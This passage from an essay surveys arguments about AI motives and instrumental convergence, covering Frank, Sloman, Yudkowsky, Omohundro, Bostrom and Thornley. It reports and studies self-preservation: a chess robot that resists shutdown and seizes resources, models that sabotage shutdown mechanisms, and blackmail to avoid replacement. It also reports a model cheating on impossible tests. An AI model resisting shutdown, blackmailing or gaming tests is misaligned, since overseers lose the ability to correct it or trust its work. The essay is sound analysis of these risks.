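The economist Robert Frank's account of anger raises a different difficulty for Yudkowsky, although Frank was writing about people. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), a thief wants to steal a $200 briefcase from an owner who would lose $300 in earnings by going to court. If the thief knew that the owner would weigh the costs and not go to court, he would take the briefcase. If he knows that the owner would be angry enough to go to court anyway, he leaves it alone. Anger protects the owner because he would not recalculate after the theft. Loyalty works similarly, since people want partners who will not cheat them even when they could gain by it.

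When Yudkowsky compared an instinct for retaliation with a subgoal, he treated the instinct's indifference to circumstances only as a disadvantage. He did not mention that others might treat a machine better if they knew it would retaliate regardless. He did recognize this kind of benefit in human loyalty, but he conceded that such loyalty is not a convergent subgoal, meaning one useful for a wide range of supergoals. He warned that an AI that was merely our ally might "pension us off" with 1% of the galaxy and keep the rest.

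An optimizer might be able to make such commitments by changing its own goals. It would normally have a reason not to, because a future self with different goals would be less likely to achieve the present ones. Omohundro described three exceptions. The machine might have an odd goal that refers to its own utility function. It might delete a part of the function that takes up too much storage and will probably never matter. In the third case, which he credited to Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, the machine could add a desire for retribution against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating would leave it worse off, and let potential attackers see the change.

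In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) made a similar exception for what he called social signalling. An agent that loses good deals because nobody trusts it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify the change. Miller and colleagues add that an AGI could discourage blackmail by publicly changing its utility function so that giving in would be terrible by its own standards. They argue that a machine would usually make such a change only if it expected to serve its old goals better by doing so, cared how others would treat it, and could let them see at least part of its new goals.

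Commitments of this kind have some of the drawbacks of human pride. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that refuses to accept less than $80 will probably get it from a flexible partner, but two such agents will get nothing. A machine that refuses all blackmail would also need to distinguish blackmail from ordinary trade. Insisting on $80 looks somewhat like blackmail, while a barista who refuses to sell a latte for less than $3.95 is only charging for a product.

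Frank's point therefore requires a change to the account in *Creating Friendly AI*. Calculating afresh each time cannot fully replace anger and loyalty, so a machine may need a lasting disposition to punish or to stay loyal. That disposition would be close to a functional emotion, though it need not resemble human anger in other ways, since the machine could choose when to adopt it and what would trigger it. Such a disposition also gives people little protection from a machine that no longer needs them. Miller and colleagues note that an AGI far more powerful than everyone around it would not have to worry about how others treated it, and so would have no reason to change its goals to win their trust.

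### Many motives and limited time

Twenty years before *Creating Friendly AI*, the philosopher Aaron Sloman and his colleague Monica Croucher argued in *Why robots will have emotions* (1981) that intelligent robots would have emotions whether or not anyone wanted them to. They described emotions as the product of interactions among motives, beliefs and perceptions. When something fulfils or violates one motive, or seems about to, it can disturb the processes that serve other motives. Sloman defended the idea again in an online discussion in 1990, agreeing that emotions might emerge from the behaviour a system needs to survive in the real world.

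Suppose a household robot is cooking dinner when a child starts to climb a bookcase. The robot does not have time to compare every possible danger with every step of the recipe, so it needs a quick alarm that can interrupt the cooking. If the alarm is hard to silence, the robot's attention will keep returning to the child after the danger has passed, and it will cook less well. This is much like anxiety, although no one designed the robot to be anxious. The argument does not depend on the robot having evolved, so Yudkowsky's point that complex adaptations do not appear in code by accident does not refute it.

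Yudkowsky accepted much of the premise. In his example of an AI that is punched, the AI still shifts its attention. He also wrote that limited computing power would force any working mind to depart from the neat mathematics of expected utility. In another of his examples, people sense at once that dropping a refrigerator out of a third-floor window could do irreversible harm, and that opening a bottle of Coke could not. An AI that gave both actions the same brief check might fail to notice the people on the pavement, however much it cared about them. He proposed a fast test that would recognize potentially dangerous actions and trigger a more thorough check, which is part of what fear does for people.

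He could still deny that the interruptions must lead to emotional turmoil. In his design every subgoal gets its value from the supergoals, so the AI can settle a conflict between two subgoals by comparing their values, and the rejected subgoal then needs no further attention. *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) concerns a different kind of agent, which has many independent motives and no single goal at the top. In such an agent, a rejected motive may keep drawing attention. The strength of the objection therefore depends on which kind of machine people build.

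Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who took part in the mailing-list debates of the 2000s, doubted that Yudkowsky's kind of goal system would work. He called it a "goal stack" and argued that a goal such as making people happy is too vague to guide a mind until another part of the mind has interpreted it. He proposed a motivational system in which a very large number of weak constraints would jointly influence what the machine thinks and does. He believed this would also be safer, because one misread instruction could not override everything else. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had built a working general intelligence.

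Language models are closer to Loosemore's picture in one respect, since nobody writes a supergoal into them. They also do not always give up as calmly as the AI in the thunderstorm. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, cheated desperately on impossible programming tests. This cannot settle whether Sloman and Croucher were right, because the model could have learned desperation from its training text without needing it to manage competing motives.

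## If it feels no hatred, why would it be dangerous?

A machine that feels nothing towards people can still harm them if doing so helps it reach its goal. Yudkowsky described this danger in *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, but he thought a well-designed machine would avoid it. Omohundro made it the centre of his argument in 2008, and in 2012 Bostrom set it out as two theses.

### A minor problem in 2001

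Yudkowsky called a subgoal convergent if it serves so many different supergoals that it will turn up even when nobody designs it in. Survival is the obvious example, but he thought that in a typical goal system it was only a means to a more general end, a future that contains a capable entity with the same goals. If such an entity arrived from the star Aldebaran, it would serve that end just as well as the machine's own survival would.

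He listed some convergent subgoals that designers could welcome, such as curiosity and self-improvement, and others they should prevent, such as turning human bodies into "computronium", matter rearranged to do computing. A machine might gain very little by converting the whole solar system this way, but it would still do so if its goals gave no value to what was already there.

Yudkowsky nevertheless wrote that convergent subgoals were "not a killer problem", because a subgoal cannot override the supergoal it serves. In his example, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and it kills everyone by turning the solar system into computers to do so. A Friendly AI would be working on the proof because a person wanted it, so killing that person would defeat the purpose. The disaster could still happen if the AI failed to foresee the consequences,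 but he thought this unlikely in a machine able to dismantle planets. It could also happen if the designers made the proof the AI's supergoal, which he attributed to "sheer gibbering stupidity".

Yudkowsky's reassurance applies only to a machine whose Friendliness works. He recognized this and gave the danger of conversion as the main reason for making sure the first superintelligence is Friendly.

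### The chess robot

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), posted online a few months before its publication, defines a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk in Memphis in March 2008, Omohundro gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Unless its designers were very careful, he said, it would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources. He compared it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". An earlier paper of his, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), had likened the worst traits of such systems to those of psychopaths. The chess robot would behave this way without anger or cruelty, because each action leads to more chess.

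Omohundro's derivation starts with self-improvement. Changing its own code is one of the most valuable things the robot can do, because a better algorithm would help it in every future game. It is also one of the most dangerous, because a slip that altered the robot's goals would make it act wrongly, by its present standards, from then on. The robot therefore needs to work out exactly what its goals are, even if its designers left them implicit in the code. Omohundro doubted that anyone could prevent self-improvement. If designers made the robot feel sick at the thought of changing its code, it might build other machines to do the work.

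Omohundro then moved from goals to a utility function. He imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever, using up time and fuel, without ending up better off by their own standards. Other people could also exploit such preferences for profit. He used a theorem from economics to show that any agent is vulnerable to such losses unless it acts as if it maximizes expected utility. Business rivals and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that others are already exploiting. A machine that can inspect its own design could look for all its weaknesses, and would have a reason to fix any that didn't take too many resources to fix.

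Once the robot has a clear utility function, it will usually protect that function. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the chess robot resists a change that would make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. It also protects itself, because it can't play chess if someone switches it off. It seeks space, time, matter and energy because they help with almost any goal, and it has no particular reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalled that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the point about being switched off, while some audience members had stood up, red in the face, to argue against it.

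*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the positions it searches. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which cannot represent being unplugged, let alone resist it. Omohundro's argument applies only to a system powerful enough to act in the world and able to predict the effects of its actions there.

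### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to an end. An extremely intelligent machine could therefore have counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, as its only final goal.

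Bostrom linked the thesis to the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn everything about morality and still not care about it. The thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, because a machine might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might become very intelligent without acquiring them. Bostrom also used the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will happen on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at making plans.

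Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that certain means improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, better technology and more resources. He took the idea from Omohundro but disliked the word "drive" because, he explained in a footnote, it suggests a felt urge of the kind that willpower can sometimes resist. Filing a tax return is a convergent subgoal for people in modern societies, because it averts trouble that would interfere with most of their other goals, but nobody would normally say that people have a drive to do it.

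He also relied less on the danger of exploitation. An agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, he wrote, may lose little by having some inconsistent beliefs. His argument requires only that things like resources be useful for many goals.

Together, the two theses explain how a machine could turn against people without any change of feeling. A machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with us as long as cooperation produced more digits. Bostrom wrote that "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn" if it predicted that destroying humanity would produce more.

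The idea that an indifferent AI could be dangerous became common in later writing on AI safety. Yudkowsky's best-known statement of it is in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited. He wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider audience, and Yudkowsky and Soares still held to it in 2025. On this view, a machine without hatred is safe only if its goals give enough weight to people, or if people can stop it.

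### Possible goals and finished goals

The orthogonality thesis is easier to defend than it may seem, because it is only about what is possible. In an exchange with Yudkowsky, the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", although he found the rest of Yudkowsky's statement of the thesis too full of jargon to judge. Bostrom noted that the thesis does not mean it would be easy to give a superintelligence any chosen goal. The thesis also leaves open how likely a machine is to be indifferent to people.

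Bostrom's argument also needed the claim that simple goals, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than human values. This is plausible if programmers write the goal directly into the code. It is less plausible for language models, which learn much about human values from their training text and have no line of code that sets a single final goal. But a model can know about human values without acting on them, so this does not show that its goals will be good.

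The convergence thesis also has exceptions, and Yudkowsky had described some of them in 2001. A machine whose supergoal is to destroy itself will not try to survive. If a machine's goal cannot be undone once achieved, the machine has no reason to survive after achieving it. He guessed that such a machine would then fall idle, carry on with some leftover subgoal, or act at random.

Bostrom argued that even a goal such as "make 32 paperclips" might never be finished. Suppose that success is worth 1 to the machine and that it is 99.9% sure it has succeeded. Another round of checks and repairs that raises the probability to 99.99% is worth 0.0009. This is more than the machine would gain by stopping, so it keeps checking and may acquire more resources to do so. If the extra round used up something the machine valued at even 0.001, it would stop. The argument therefore holds only if the machine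 is never completely certain and nothing it values counts against continuing. Designers might be able to change the second condition.

### Does a clever machine have to be a maximizer?

Omohundro relied on a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Under this theorem, an agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility if, and only if, its preferences meet four conditions. One condition, completeness, is that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) pointed out that the theorem does not mention exploitation. He traced the claim that all agents who don't act this way are exploitable to Omohundro's 2007 paper, and said Omohundro had overlooked completeness there.

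Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album might have no preference. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. But they might well still have no preference after the dollar is added, in which case Thornley says they have a preferential gap.

His argument can be illustrated with Omohundro's cities. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York but has a gap in its preferences between Chicago and each of the others. It might go from Memphis to Chicago and then to New York, ending up somewhere it likes less than where it began. To avoid this, it needs only a rule against choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up Memphis, it would stay in Chicago. The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that it can foresee the choices ahead and its preferences are not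 circular. The driver who keeps circling the cities is still making a mistake, but can correct it without becoming a maximizer.

Rohin Shah raised a different problem in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, summarizes his argument that any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. Even the endless drive between the three cities is ideal for an agent that values exactly that drive. Calling a machine a maximizer therefore tells us little until we know its utility function. Grace (2021) disagreed in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that there is still pressure toward goal-directed behaviour. Grace's claim is closer to what Omohundro's argument needs, because a machine that already has preferences about outcomes has a reason to stop wasting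 effort.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that exact maximization is too hard to compute, and that a machine with limited resources may do better by its own standards without trying to approximate it.

Training may nevertheless push machines towards complete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who provide judgements for training AI systems generally have to choose between two options and cannot call them incomparable. Researchers face a similar difficulty when they study a finished model. *Utility Engineering* (2025) inferred language models' utilities mainly by asking the models which of two outcomes they preferred. One such question cannot distinguish indifference from a gap in the model's preferences. Telling them apart would require a test like the extra dollar.

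These objections weaken Omohundro's argument that a machine would become a maximizer to avoid being exploited more than they weaken Bostrom's argument. Money or computing power could still help a machine with gaps in its preferences get the things it does prefer.

### Would ethics pay?

Mark Waser, another AI researcher, accepted that intelligent machines would have convergent subgoals but thought that cooperation was one of them. In 2008 he argued that ethics is an "attractor", a pattern of behaviour that intelligent beings tend to settle into. He recalled in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* (2014) that he had offered humans as evidence. He wrote that a selfish agent with any foresight will realize that it can ignore others only briefly before the villagers come with pitchforks and torches.

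The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2008), in *Ethics as an Attractor*, thought this might be true among beings of roughly equal ability. If one group were far more capable, he expected its members to treat one another ethically and exploit everyone else. Waser replied that slavery had ended because it was less economically viable than cooperation. Goertzel answered that slavery was a poor test, since enslaved people had never been much less capable than their owners. Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman made a similar objection to Waser in 2010. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) reports Fox's argument that this sort of benevolence depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward an agent, and that people may be unable to do this with a superintelligence.

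Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, examined the dispute with a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the state of each region. Suppose that people live in one of them, and let:

- *u* be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without taking anything from the human one;
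- *v* be the utility it could get from the other regions with resources from the human one;
- *d* be the largest difference that the state of the human region can make to its utility.

If taking the resources more than pays for itself, every optimal plan takes them whenever:

*v* > *u* + *d*

For an agent indifferent to the human region, *d* is zero, so any gain is enough. Such an agent will trade with people only while trade brings in more than force would. The far greater energy elsewhere in the universe doesn't change this, because the agent can take that as well.

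Caring about the region may not protect it either. In a simplified version of the model, each region is a row of zeros and ones, and the agent wants as many ones as possible. It can burn a digit for energy and use the energy to change another digit. When the agent values the ones in the human region, it leaves at most one zero there and turns the rest into ones or burns them. People who liked the original pattern would lose it in either case.

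The model assumes that the agent is a maximizer and can find the best plan, so it does not answer Thornley's argument. It also places the agent outside the world it acts on, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent. But it does show that Waser's argument fails for a maximizer that is much stronger than everyone else and does not share human values.

By 2014 Waser still expected cooperation to win eventually, but he accepted that a badly designed machine could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem. He proposed building in moral emotions that the machine could not alter, much as people cannot simply switch off guilt or shame. Omohundro's example of a robot that felt sick at changing its own code suggests that a machine might look for a way around its guilt, unless avoiding harm to people was also one of its goals.

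### Evidence from current systems

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) found that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when they were told not to. Omohundro predicted this behaviour for the chess robot, but the finding does not show that the models had the robot's motive. Training rewards models for completing tasks, so they may have learned to get past obstacles without any concern for their own survival. How often they resisted also depended on the wording of the instructions.

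The blackmail experiments with an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fit Omohundro's account less well. Blackmail to avoid replacement looks like self-protection in the service of a goal, but the model's behaviour depended on how calm or desperate it was, which should not affect a cold calculation. In that model, at least, a functional emotion helped produce the behaviour he expected from a machine with no emotions.
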